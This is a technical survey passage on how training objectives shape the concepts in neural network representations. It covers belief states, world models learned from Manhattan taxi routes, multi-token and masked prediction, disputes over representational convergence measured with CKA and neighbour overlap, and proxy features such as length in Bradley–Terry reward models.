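Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect this vector to concepts. They assume that a list $c$ of hidden concepts, such as language and tone, generates the text. Each concept has a limited number of values, and the next token depends on the context only through the concepts. Bayes' rule then gives, for every combination $c$,

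$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(c\mid x,y).$$

Average this over all combinations with weights $p(c\mid y)$, and subtract the same expression for a reference token $y_0$. The left side becomes $h(x)\cdot(u_y-u_{y_0})$. On the right, the first term becomes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of the combinations, and the second does not depend on the context. Solving for $h(x)$ gives

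$$h(x)=A\,\big[\log p(c_i\mid x)\big]_i+b-\text{error},$$

where the brackets hold one entry for each combination of concepts, and the error comes from the last term of Bayes' rule. In words, the representation is approximately a linear transformation of how probable each combination of concepts is, given the context.

The error becomes small when the context and next token together nearly determine which combination of concepts is present, the tokens being compared suggest nearly the same concepts, and replacing one of these tokens with another barely changes the probability of each combination. The theory therefore does not cover text that stays ambiguous, concepts that vary continuously, or next tokens that depend on exact wording, such as the second half of a quotation, unless the wording itself counts as a concept.

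The third condition weakens the result considerably. If swapping the tokens changes no log-probability by more than $\delta$, then by Bayes' rule their log-odds given the context are within $\delta$ of their log-odds given any combination of concepts. These log-odds can therefore differ by at most $2\delta$ between two contexts. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the context's influence on the odds also goes to zero, and $h(x)$ hardly varies for fixed token vectors. The theorem thus does not establish that the approximation is good when the representation carries a lot of information.

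The approximation implies that changing one binary concept, with everything else fixed and nearly certain, moves the representation along a direction specific to that concept. This would explain why linear probes and differences of means often work. But even a perfect approximation would not make each concept a separate feature. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, and $A$ compresses their log-probabilities into perhaps a few thousand dimensions, where each neuron can depend on all of them.

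Liu and colleagues tested this on 27 binary concepts in the Llama and Pythia families and in DeepSeek-R1. They fitted a classifier for each concept, and the direction it used to separate the examples lined up with the difference in representation for that concept much more than with the differences for other concepts. The same examples supplied the differences, so some agreement was expected. They also looked for each concept among the features of four kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia models. For all four, the average correlation between the best-matching feature and the classifier's probability was below 0.8, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

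### Belief states

Many uses of a language model depend on more than the next token. A *belief state* is a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict the whole future. If $b_t$ is computed from the tokens $x_1,\dots,x_t$, it is a belief state when

$$P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_T\mid b_t)=P(x_{t+1},\dots,x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The complete history also satisfies this definition, so a belief state is useful only if it is much shorter than the history. For a taxi on a street map, the current intersection and the destination may be enough, whatever route the taxi has taken so far.

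In a language with only two sentences, "L . . . L" and "R . . . R", the token after the first dot is always another dot. A belief state at that point must still record whether the sentence began with L or R, because that determines how it ends. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size, has to carry this information through all three dots. A transformer keeps a representation of every earlier token, so at the last dot its attention layers can retrieve the first letter directly. Its representations of the earlier dots do not need to contain the letter, and including it would not lower the loss.

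A network can form a belief state even when its training objective doesn't pressure it to. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) used data from a simple random process with hidden states. An ideal observer's beliefs about the current hidden state of this process form a fractal pattern, and a linear projection of a trained transformer's final activations closely reproduced that pattern. Next-token prediction already requires a network to distinguish beliefs that give different odds for the next token. The L and R example is harder because different beliefs lead to the same next token.

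### Taxi rides in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) is the best-known evidence that a network can predict accurately without a coherent model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained one model on shortest paths, one on shortest paths through maps with randomly altered distances, and one on random walks. All three models chose a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time.

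Checking whether a model's turns are legal is a weak test, because many places allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. With 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

They therefore compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so they sampled continuations of one route and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. A perfect model would score 1, while the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05.

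They also drew the map implied by each model's routes. The random-walk model's map included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. A map drawn from true routes with random errors added at the same rate was much cleaner. When detours replaced each model's chosen turn with its least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, only 51 percent of the random-walk model's routes were valid, and the other two models produced no valid routes.

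*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) overturns part of this interpretation. The researchers found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each intersection, and for 99.6 percent of intersections these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy on new rides. The model also used these directions to choose turns. In 200 test cases, the researchers subtracted the direction for the taxi's position and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position 93 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when they used random intersections.

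The map fails in use because the directions for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the representation. The signal for a taxi's position weakens when the taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training. The direction for a wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes from the continuation test. The model's activations identified the correct shared intersection in all of them, including the 94 pairs that failed. Adding the correct position's direction after every turn raised the test score from 0.524 to 0.691.

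A model may therefore have a coherent map inside even if the map drawn from its outputs is incoherent. The original conclusion still looks right for the models trained on shortest paths and altered distances, where only 12.7 and 17.1 percent of intersections passed the same 90 percent test. All three models had the same objective, so the training data made the difference. Random walks contain far more examples of what happens after a wrong turn than shortest paths do. A designer who wants a coherent map should probably vary the data before changing the objective.

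### Predicting the next representation

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added an objective that rewards belief states directly. It applies the idea of latent prediction, familiar from video models, to the transformer's final layer. A small second network $q$ receives the representation $h_t$ and the next token, and predicts the next representation. In the one-step version, the loss is

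$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)+\lambda_1\,\ell(\hat h_{t+1},h_{t+1})+\lambda_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big)\Big],$$

with $\hat h_{t+1}=q(h_t,x_{t+1})$. The second term measures the distance between the predicted and actual representations. The third compares the next-token probabilities that follow from each. The extra terms treat $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target, so training can't lower them simply by moving the target towards the prediction. The transformer can generate text without $q$ once training is over.

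Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token probabilities and the predicted representations are both exactly right, $h_t$ is a belief state. In the two-sentence language, the representation at the last dot must contain the first letter, because the next token depends on it. But $q$ has to predict that representation from the previous one and a dot, and the dot carries no information about the letter. So the previous representation must contain the letter too, and the same argument applies all the way back to the start. In general, $h_t$ gives the probabilities of the next token, $q$ then gives $h_{t+1}$ for each possible token, and repeating these two steps gives the probability of any future text:

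$$P(x_{t+1},x_{t+2}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=p(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)\;p\big(x_{t+2}\mid q(h_t,x_{t+1})\big)$$

The theorem guarantees that the representation contains enough information about the past, but it doesn't rule out extra information that no longer matters. For example, a taxi model could satisfy both conditions and still represent two routes to the same corner differently. Whether training removes such details is an empirical question.

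On random walks through Manhattan, the added objective improved the results:

| Objective | Valid routes | Same continuations from the same place | Effective dimensions | Valid routes with random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85.0% |
| Several tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95.0% |
| Next representation added | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95.0% |

"Effective dimensions" measures how many directions the final representations mainly occupy. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data because results had not settled after the single pass that Vafa and colleagues used. A low score after one pass may therefore partly reflect too little training.

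The best evidence about an internal concept comes from Beckmann and colleagues, who trained two smaller models of the same size on random walks, one with the added objective and one without. Both encoded nearly every intersection. But given the taxi's state and a turn, a linear probe found the next intersection 94.8 percent of the time in the model with the added objective and 81.9 percent in the other. Streets connect one position to the next, so the added objective should favour a concept of streets. The comparison covers only one model of each kind, and the probe doesn't show whether the models rely on the streets they encode.

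Performance differed more on two planning tasks. In one of them, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 33.1 percent with next-token prediction to 54.8 percent when the model also predicted one representation ahead, averaged over three random starts.

In the other task, a graph has several arms that meet at a central node, and the model must write out the path from the centre to a given end node. During training the model sees the correct earlier nodes, so after the first step it can follow the current arm. Only the first step, choosing the arm, requires looking ahead, and models trained on next-token prediction have difficulty learning it. With the added objective, models solved close to 100 percent of the problems on all three graph sizes.

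The benefits for ordinary language are much smaller so far. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. Two-step prediction gave an average accuracy of 59.21 percent on multiple-choice tests, compared with 58.82 percent for next-token training alone, and one-step prediction gave no gain. Perplexity on new web text, which measures next-token error, rose slightly from 10.52 to 10.88. Storing information about the distant future in the same vector that predicts the next token may make that prediction slightly worse. The method looks most promising for tasks with a definite state to track, and predicting one step ahead adds almost nothing to training time.

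### Predicting several tokens

*Multi-token prediction* is a simpler way to make a model represent the future. Extra output networks predict later tokens from the same representation, and the loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x_{t+k}\mid h_t)$$

In the two-sentence language, the last letter comes three tokens after the first dot. With $K=3$, the representation of that dot must contain the letter, but with $K=2$ it doesn't have to. A long enough horizon doesn't guarantee a belief state, because the loss scores each future token separately. Suppose one context leads to "a a" or "b b" with equal probability, and another to "a b" or "b a". In both contexts, each token is equally likely to be "a" or "b", so this loss doesn't require the representation to distinguish them.

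Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, identify a strength and a fault that have the same cause. Take two paths, $A\to C\to E$ and $B\to D\to E$. Let $B_{mA}$ be a model's score for moving from $A$ to an intermediate state $m$, and let $T_{Em}$ be its score for reaching $E$ from $m$. In a linear model, the two-step score for reaching $E$ from $A$ is

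$$s_{EA}=\sum_m T_{Em}B_{mA},\qquad \frac{\partial s_{EA}}{\partial B_{DA}}=T_{ED}.$$

$T_{ED}$ is positive because $D$ leads to $E$. So training the model to predict $E$ two steps after $A$ strengthens the move from $A$ to $D$, even though that move never occurs in the data. The same coupling pulls together the representations of states that share a future, which is useful when they really are the same state.

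Both effects appeared in small transformers trained on artificial graphs. On random graphs, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the average similarity of representations with the same next position and goal from 0.29 to 0.44. But it also raised the average probability of an illegal shortcut towards a shared future from 0.000027 to 0.000104, and lowered the total probability of legal moves from 0.995 to 0.985. Even that small drop matters, because one illegal move ruins a route.

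To reduce the shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues trained each predicted future representation to match the one the transformer computes when it reads the true intermediate tokens. They also pulled the predicted representation towards the fixed vector for the target token. With four-token prediction, these two corrections lowered the probability of an illegal shortcut to 0.000063 and raised that of legal moves to 0.990. On shortest paths through Manhattan, the continuation score rose from 0.108 with next-token training to 0.114 with eight-token prediction and 0.143 with the corrections added, still far below the scores of models trained on random walks. The corrections did not make the eight-token model better at telling different places apart. Its precision was 0.285 with them and 0.293 without them, compared with 0.357 for next-token training.

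### Masked and diffusion training

*Masked language modelling* hides a random share of the tokens and trains the network to recover them from the text on both sides. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid\text{visible tokens}).$$

When predicting a token, a model trained on next-token prediction can use only earlier tokens, while a model trained on masked prediction can use all the visible ones. Comparing the two objectives therefore usually means comparing two attention patterns as well.

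The best evidence about performance comes from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*. They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion weights, with the same architecture and the same texts in the same order, then fine-tuned them more than 15,000 times in total. Masked training did better on classifying texts and answering questions. Next-token training did as well or better on labelling individual tokens, such as names, and came close on document search. Models trained on next-token prediction also learned faster at first and were less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning. For a fixed amount of training, using next-token prediction for the first quarter and masked prediction for the rest did better than masked prediction alone.

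*Look Ahead or Look Around?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for masking's advantage in classification. Under a simplified loss, both next-token prediction and masking amount to compressing a table of how often each context occurs with each target token. Masking gives a context targets in many positions instead of one, so more contexts share targets and therefore get similar representations. This resembles the coupling in multi-token prediction. Shared targets are a plausible reason why texts on the same subject cluster together, but the proof about masking concerns a toy language in which every token reveals the class of its text.

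These results don't establish which concepts the models encode. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a good score may come from concepts that formed during pretraining or from ones that fine-tuning added quickly. All the models also used two-sided attention during fine-tuning, which was new to those pretrained on next-token prediction.

*Masked diffusion* extends the masked objective to generating text. Training varies the share of hidden tokens from almost none to all, and the trained model generates text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over many steps. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of children's stories for 20,000 steps. The next-token model began to overfit after 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end. Of 1,000 stories from the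 next-token model, 99.8 percent began with the same word. Only 3.3 percent had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4 percent of the diffusion model's stories.

Greater variety isn't necessarily better, since the diffusion model made more grammatical errors and put "Once upon a time" in the middle of one sample. It also had 31.6 percent more weights and used a different sampling method with a penalty on repetition. Vicentino measured only training and outputs, so the experiment provides no evidence about internal concepts.

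*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal representations of existing models, which differ in more than their objective. In LLaDA, trained from scratch by diffusion, representations hardly changed direction from one layer to the next over the first 13 or so layers. In Qwen2.5, trained on next-token prediction, they changed much more. LLaDA kept 94 percent of its score on school mathematics problems with six layers skipped, while Qwen2.5 kept 42 percent of its score with four skipped. A third model, Dream-7B, started from Qwen2.5's weights and was then trained by diffusion, but its layers still behaved much like Qwen2.5's.

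Goel and colleagues attribute the early redundancy to the diffusion objective, but LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data and architecture. The similarity between Dream-7B and Qwen2.5 is more informative because it suggests that a later objective can leave much of the earlier organisation in place. These measurements concern how computation is spread across layers, and two models could spread it very differently while encoding the same concepts. The models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues released would allow a better test because they were trained on the same texts in the same order. Researchers could probe matched pairs for a particular concept before fine-tuning, then edit its representation to see whether the predictions change.

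## Check whether different objectives lead to the same representation

Different pretraining objectives seem to favour different concepts. For example, cultural concepts were easier to find in CLIP than in DINOv2. These differences might shrink as networks improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input converge towards one shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is true, a designer with a large enough network could choose whichever objective is cheapest, and a concept found in one capable network should also appear in the others.

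### Reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues argue that the more data and tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. They also expect larger networks to come closer to the best representation, if there is one. Where several solutions remain, networks tend to learn simple ones, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size. This could be a problem for a designer, because the same tendency could make networks converge on the same proxy.

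They also describe an idealised case in which convergence is certain. Suppose a contrastive learner treats two observations $a$ and $b$ as a match if they occur close together in time. The best representation then satisfies

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c,$$

where the fraction is how many times more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance, and $c$ is a constant. If pictures and descriptions both record every event without losing any information, events occur together equally often in both. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text would then learn the same dot products, and so the same distances. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how similar the two can become. They also expect systems built for one narrow purpose to find shortcuts that others don't share.

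### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

Neuron 7 in one network has no counterpart in another, so researchers compare how two networks arrange the same $n$ inputs. *Neighbour overlap*, the main measure in Huh and colleagues' work, is the average share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

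Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network $A$. The score is 1 if every input has the same neighbours in both networks, and averages $k/(n-1)$ if the two networks are unrelated.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the dot products between representations. Subtract the average representation from each one, and let $K_{ij}$ and $L_{ij}$ be the dot products between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the two networks. Then

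$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

It is 1 if the two sets of dot products differ only in scale. Rotating a representation changes neither measure.

The two measures can disagree completely. Take two pictures of gulls and two of sparrows, and suppose that each of three networks places them at the corners of a rectangle:

| Network | Distance between birds of the same kind | Distance between the two kinds |
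|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.1 | 1 |

In A and B, each gull's nearest neighbour is the other gull, and likewise for the sparrows, so neighbour overlap with $k=1$ is 1. But A separates the two kinds of bird widely and B hardly does. For rectangles with sides $s,t$ and $s',t'$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{s^2s'^2+t^2t'^2}{\sqrt{(s^4+t^4)(s'^4+t'^4)}},$$

which gives 0.78 for A and B. For B and C it gives 0.98, because their distances are almost the same. Yet in C each gull is closest to a sparrow, so B and C have no nearest neighbours in common.

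### Similarity among capable models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. Models that performed well on more tasks in a standard benchmark had more similar representations. They also compared vision models' representations of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with language models' representations of the captions. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated networks, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong alignment. The objective still made a difference, because CLIP's image encoders, which learn from captions, overlapped more with language models than other vision models did, and further training on ImageNet labels reduced this overlap.

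Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether such comparisons depend on which pictures are used. They computed CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then checked whether the pairs most similar on one dataset were also most similar on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756. How well the pattern carried over depended mainly on the training objective and little on architecture. The pattern was most stable among self-supervised models, which learn from pictures without labels or captions. It was least stable when models trained on captions were paired with models trained on labels.

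This result is about how stable the similarities between models are, not how high they are. The models trained on captions, rather than the self-supervised models, were the most similar to one another. The comparison also didn't control for training data, which varied with the objective. For example, only models trained on captions used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled collection, learned from labels.

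Ciernik and colleagues also found many pairs of models that both classified ImageNet well but had dissimilar representations. They found no such pairs on datasets devoted to a single subject, such as flowers. This is probably because varied photographs contain more clues, such as an object's surroundings, so networks can classify them accurately using different clues. High accuracy on a broad test is therefore weak evidence that two networks have similar representations.

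### Correcting for chance

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the evidence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what representations converge to. Most of the dispute in 2026 concerns vision and language models, which differ in data and architecture as well as objective. The dispute is still relevant here because researchers use the same measures to compare objectives.

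*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. With 1,024 inputs and thousands of neurons, even unrelated representations have a CKA well above zero. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances of a coincidental match.

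To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, recomputed the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times. If $c$ is a threshold that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed, a raw score $s$ becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student.

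The correction has a problem of its own, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) identified in *From Plato to Aristotle*. For one pair of layers, the average CKA after shuffling is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}{n-1},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ measure how many directions each layer's activity is effectively spread over. The threshold for the highest score follows whichever pair of layers has the largest such value, even if the best match is elsewhere. If that value grows with model size faster than the raw score does, the correction can reverse a trend.

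Shi and colleagues measured each trend as the rank correlation between the score and model size, where 1 means the score always rises with size and −1 means it always falls. The correction changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 for three sizes of the language model LLaMA. When they fixed the layers in advance, the trend kept its direction in all four language model families they tested, though two of the families had only three sizes each. In the Pythia family, the correction hardly changed the trend, contrary to a prediction they had recorded beforehand.

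Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before comparing networks, a seemingly minor choice that had a larger effect. When Shi and colleagues left out this step, the trend in CKA at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models changed from 0.70 to −1.00, and the trend in neighbour overlap changed from 0.84 to −0.92. Trends that depend this much on preprocessing are poor evidence for or against convergence.

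### Larger test sets

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questions the evidence from nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be only loosely related to it, because the set contains nothing closer. In a much larger collection, a vision model may find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. The overlap between DINOv2's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions to 0.008 on 15 million.

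When Koepke and colleagues kept $k$ at 1 percent of the collection's size, overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. This is compatible with the collapse at ten neighbours, because ten is about 1 percent of 1,024 pictures but less than a millionth of 15 million. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on another collection and attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale. Vision and language models thus agree on broad categories but much less on fine distinctions. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain the whole gap.

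Comparisons within one kind of input are more relevant to the choice of objective. Pairs such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, or two sizes of one language model, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the large collections. That is far more than vision and language models share, but many neighbours still differ. In Shi and colleagues' tests, overlap between different vision models typically fell by more than half as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, but it barely changed between Pythia language models that differed only in their random starts. Comparing vision models with language models is not a matched test, but the contrast suggests that fine structure depends on how a network is trained.

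### Spanning trees and distances

Neighbour overlap ignores how distant groups of inputs relate to each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all $n$ inputs using $n-1$ links with the smallest possible total length. The proportion of links that two networks share rose with model size. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this proportion had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap. The paper concludes that networks also converge on global structure.

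However, the two measures overlap by construction, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour (unless distances are tied). Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 percent of the links two networks shared. The other shared links were more common than chance would explain, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size. The evidence for convergence on global structure is therefore weaker than the correlation suggests.

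You and colleagues also tested whether shared links had similar lengths, after putting both networks on a common scale. They gave each shared link the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two networks. With $\tau=0.01$, a difference of 1 percent reduces the weight to 0.37. At that setting, the average scores for neighbours and trees fell to 5.8 and 5.5 percent of their original values. Such a strict test would lower almost any score, so the more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened.

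Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute arises because these studies apply criteria of different strength. Two networks that agree exactly on all distances must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on neighbours and spanning trees, but the reverse does not hold. Huh and colleagues describe idealised networks that agree on all distances, but their evidence comes from neighbours, which are among the weakest criteria. These implications hold only for exact agreement. For example, networks B and C above have a CKA of 0.98 but no nearest neighbours in common.

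### Two contrastive losses

Comparisons between existing models cannot isolate the objective, so Shi and colleagues also trained their own. They compared InfoNCE with the *spectral contrastive loss*,

$$-2\,\mathbb E\,[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)]+\mathbb E\,\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big],$$

which also pulls matched inputs together and pushes unmatched ones apart. In an idealised model, the best spectral representation has dot products equal to the ratio of how often two inputs match to how often they would by chance. The best InfoNCE representation has dot products that follow the logarithm of the same ratio. A logarithm preserves order, so the two losses should produce the same neighbours but different distances. After scaling every representation to length 1, a squared distance $D$ under InfoNCE becomes

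$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

under the spectral loss, where $t$ is the temperature. With $t=0.3$, squared distances of 0.6 and 1.2 become 1.26 and 1.73, so a squared distance that was twice as large as another is now only 37 percent larger.

Shi and colleagues used a small artificial world with 256 possible inputs, so they could compute the best representation for each loss exactly. With $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) training examples, 94 of 96 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral learners ranked the distances between eight test inputs in the same order. The distances themselves still differed, however much data the learners had. All nine main predictions, recorded before testing, held, but two secondary ones about the size of the disagreements failed.

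The prediction failed in real networks. Shi and colleagues trained networks with each loss on 500,000 small images from the CIFAR-5m dataset. All 64 pairs of an InfoNCE network and a spectral network failed the test of agreement on neighbours. If the theory held, an increasing function would convert one network's distances into the other's. The best such function removed a median of only 15 percent of the mismatch that remained after a fit by shifting and rescaling, compared with all of it in a control where the theoretical relation held exactly.

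This is the most direct evidence here that capable learning methods don't have to converge on the same representation, because even two closely related losses led to different neighbours. It also qualifies the earlier finding that five contrastive formulas gave almost the same ImageNet accuracy, since the formula may hardly affect accuracy and still change how a network arranges its inputs. The networks were small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't rule out convergence at a larger scale.

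### Similarity scores and a particular concept

Two networks can encode the same concepts even if their similarity scores are low. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders on the same objective from different random starts. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 500 pairs met their similarity criteria for neighbours, distances or CKA, even with unlimited data. With the penalty, at least 488 of the 500 pairs met all the criteria. The best solutions in this model differ only by an invertible linear transformation, so a linear probe can read the same information from each. A low score may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

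High similarity can also hide a missing concept. Suppose that background and bird vary independently in the test pictures, and that the background accounts for ten times as much of a network's variation as the bird does. This is about the ratio that Lampinen and colleagues found between an easy and a hard property. If a second network encodes the background identically but contains nothing about the bird, the CKA between the two is

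$$\frac{10\times 10}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\times 10}\approx 0.995.$$

Two networks may also be similar because they learned the same proxy, or because they learned different features that occur together in the test pictures. If every waterbird in those pictures is on water, a network that encodes the bird and one that encodes the background may group the pictures in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related philosophical objection to the Platonic hypothesis, arguing that without an independent criterion for what a representation is about, similarity may reflect a spurious correlation rather than a shared concept.

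Similarity scores are useful for checking whether changing the objective had any effect. The comparison needs to use the same data, architecture, layers and preprocessing throughout. It also needs a baseline, which is how much networks differ when only their random initialization changes. If networks trained with different objectives differ more than this baseline, the objective has changed how they arrange the test inputs.

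To find out whether the change involves the intended concept, a designer can use pictures of each kind of bird on both backgrounds and count how many of a picture's nearest neighbours in the representation show the same kind of bird and how many share its background. Even if most neighbours share the background, the network may encode the kind of bird in a direction with little variation. The designer therefore also needs a linear probe to check for that encoding and an intervention to test whether the network relies on it.

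## Train a reward model and find out what it rewards

A reward model provides a measure of whether an answer is good, which pretraining objectives lack. To make one, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to score the response that people chose above the one they rejected. If the reward model learns a proxy for answer quality, that proxy can affect every chatbot trained with its scores.

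### The Bradley–Terry loss

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be the chosen and rejected responses. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of choosing $y^+$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p=\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),\qquad \mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\,[\log p]$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

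Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so this loss does not make scores comparable between prompts. Something similar happens with concepts. If the last layer computes $r=w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation at the final token, a gradient step on one pair changes $w$ in proportion to

$$(1-p)\,(h^+-h^-).$$

Anything the two activations share cancels in the subtraction. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the data contain almost no information about whether politeness is good.

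### When the correct answer is also the longer one

Suppose the reward is $r=a\,c+b\,l$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $l$ is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. In every training pair, one answer is correct and long and the other is wrong and short. People choose the correct one 88 percent of the time. The difference in scores is always $a+b$, so any weights with $a+b=2$ fit the data equally well. They give very different predictions for a new pair in which the correct answer is short and the wrong one is long:

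| Reward for correctness, $a$ | Reward for length, $b$ | Probability of the correct answer in training pairs | Probability of the correct answer in the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

More pairs of the same kind would not narrow this range. Gradient descent from zero ends at $a=b=1$ if both properties have the same scale. If length has three times the scale of correctness, as colour had three times the scale of shape in the kernel example, it ends at $a=0.2$ and $b=1.8$, and the probability for the new pair is 0.17. Length is usually far easier to extract from a text than correctness, so real reward models are more likely to give length too much weight.

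A few pairs with a short correct answer and a long wrong one would determine $a$ and $b$. If people chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time in those pairs too, minimizing the loss would also require $a-b=2$, so $a=2$ and $b=0$.

### Values inherited from the pretrained model

Preference pairs can't cover every comparison, and a reward model's scores for the comparisons they leave out depend partly on the language model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, four of which started from Google's Gemma and six from Meta's Llama. The researchers ranked one-word answers to 54 prompts by the scores each model gave them. Half the prompts were variants of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked about the worst thing.

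The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. When the question was about the greatest thing, agency words ranked higher in the Llama-based models and communion words ranked higher in the Gemma-based ones. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43).

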